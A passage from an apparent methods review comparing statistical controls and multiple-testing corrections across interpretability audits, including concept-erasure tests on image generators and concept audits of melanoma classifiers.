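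*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) audits image generators edited with six methods to stop producing a concept, such as cats or one painter's style. It tests whether features associated with the concept can still make the generators produce it. Of the 78 combinations of 13 concepts and six methods, 67 had enough usable images.

In each cell, the team selected 30 sparse-autoencoder features that responded to the concept in the original generator and responded less after the edit. One control used 30 random features. The other, the persisting-feature null, used 30 features that also responded to the concept but kept their response after the edit. The second control is more informative because it tests whether the weakening matters or any features related to the concept would give the same result.

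A cell passed if the weakened features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was significant at 0.05 in a paired test. Of the 67 cells, 22 passed under one rule for choosing where in the network to intervene, 37 passed under a second rule, and 40 passed under at least one. The team computed BH-corrected p-values for individual features but did not use them to select features, and they describe no correction across cells. The 20-point margin probably excludes most chance results. In a new test of one cell with the features fixed beforehand, the concept reappeared in 7 of 48 images, against none for random features, a difference of about 15 points that falls short of the margin.

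Shi and colleagues ran the persisting-feature null only under the first rule, and its outcome cannot change a cell's result. The weakened features did at least as well as the persisting ones in almost every cell. However, 45 of those 67 cells had already failed the main test, and two ineffective sets of features can easily tie. It would be more useful to count how many of the 22 passing cells had weakened features that clearly outperformed the persisting ones.

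Better matching can also make a failed audit valid. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) edits one visual concept at a time in skin images and measures how a classifier responds. The audit failed its own validity rule with its first set of positive controls, which were classifiers trained to detect a known concept. Edits to blood vessels and to pigmentation had changed a control's response by the same amount, apparently because the concepts occurred together in its training images. The researchers then trained new controls on pairs of images matched on the other six concepts and on the diagnosis. All 16 passed, and the audit became valid for all four concepts tested this way. They finalized the new design after the first failure but before the new runs, which makes the reversal more credible.

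### Comparing the audits

| Audit | Tests | Null or control | Correction | Findings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi, GPT-2 Small | 24,576 features | No difference between failures and successes; then without "the keys" | Holm | 146, then 5 |
| Quirke, attention heads | 18 screened cells; 8 detailed transfer tests | Damage to other prompt families; then matched transfers | None for these tests | 13 clean cells; 0 clean transfers |
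| Kendiukhov, gene geometry | 141 hypotheses | Increasingly strict nulls | None described | About 40, then 27, then fewer than 15 |
| Kendiukhov, gene attention | 95 p-values | Varies by test | BH, one family | About 66, then 63 |
| Shi and colleagues, image generators | 67 cells | Random features; persisting features | None across cells | 22 or 37, depending on the rule |
| *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* | 4 concepts | Positive controls, then matched ones | None described | Invalid, then 4 |
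| *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* | 18 cells | Zero effect | BH, one family | 14, then 14 |
| *CacheScope* | 77 comparisons | No difference between methods | BH, one family | 62, then 61 |
| *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* | 36 p-values | Zero effect | BH, one family | 22, then 20 |
| EEG audit | 945 cells | Zero drop, plus one random subspace | BH in each of 15 panels | 648 |

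In these audits, BH correction changed little when most of the p-values were already small. The larger reversals came from testing different claims on the same data: whether attention adds to single-gene measures, whether a geometric effect exceeds coexpression, or whether a head's activation moves one operation more than it moves the prompt's context. In Jiang's experiments with deleted probe directions, a more thorough eraser also reversed the conclusion without any correction. The GPT-2 Small audit may be an exception, because Holm's method probably removed hundreds of features, but the paper doesn't report how many had p-values below 0.05.

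The survival rates are not comparable. In the gene-attention audit, 66% of the p-values passed, but they came from many kinds of hypothesis. In the EEG audit, 69% of the cells passed, but that figure mostly reflects drops compared with zero. The roughly 10% of geometric hypotheses that passed the strictest null could easily be better supported than the results that passed in either of those audits. The 0.6% for GPT-2 Small depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, since adding thousands of inactive features would lower the rate and tighten Holm's threshold without changing the model. Quirke's 13 of 18 comes from a search for the best heads and is not a rate of significant tests.

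In four of the audits, readers cannot tell how much the stricter control removed. The EEG paper does not count the cells that beat the shuffled erasers. Kendiukhov reports the strictest null for nine combinations of tissue and data split, and three are positive, but does not report it for each hypothesis. Shi and colleagues do not say how many passing cells clearly beat the persisting features, and Quirke gives no confidence intervals for individual cells in the head transfers.
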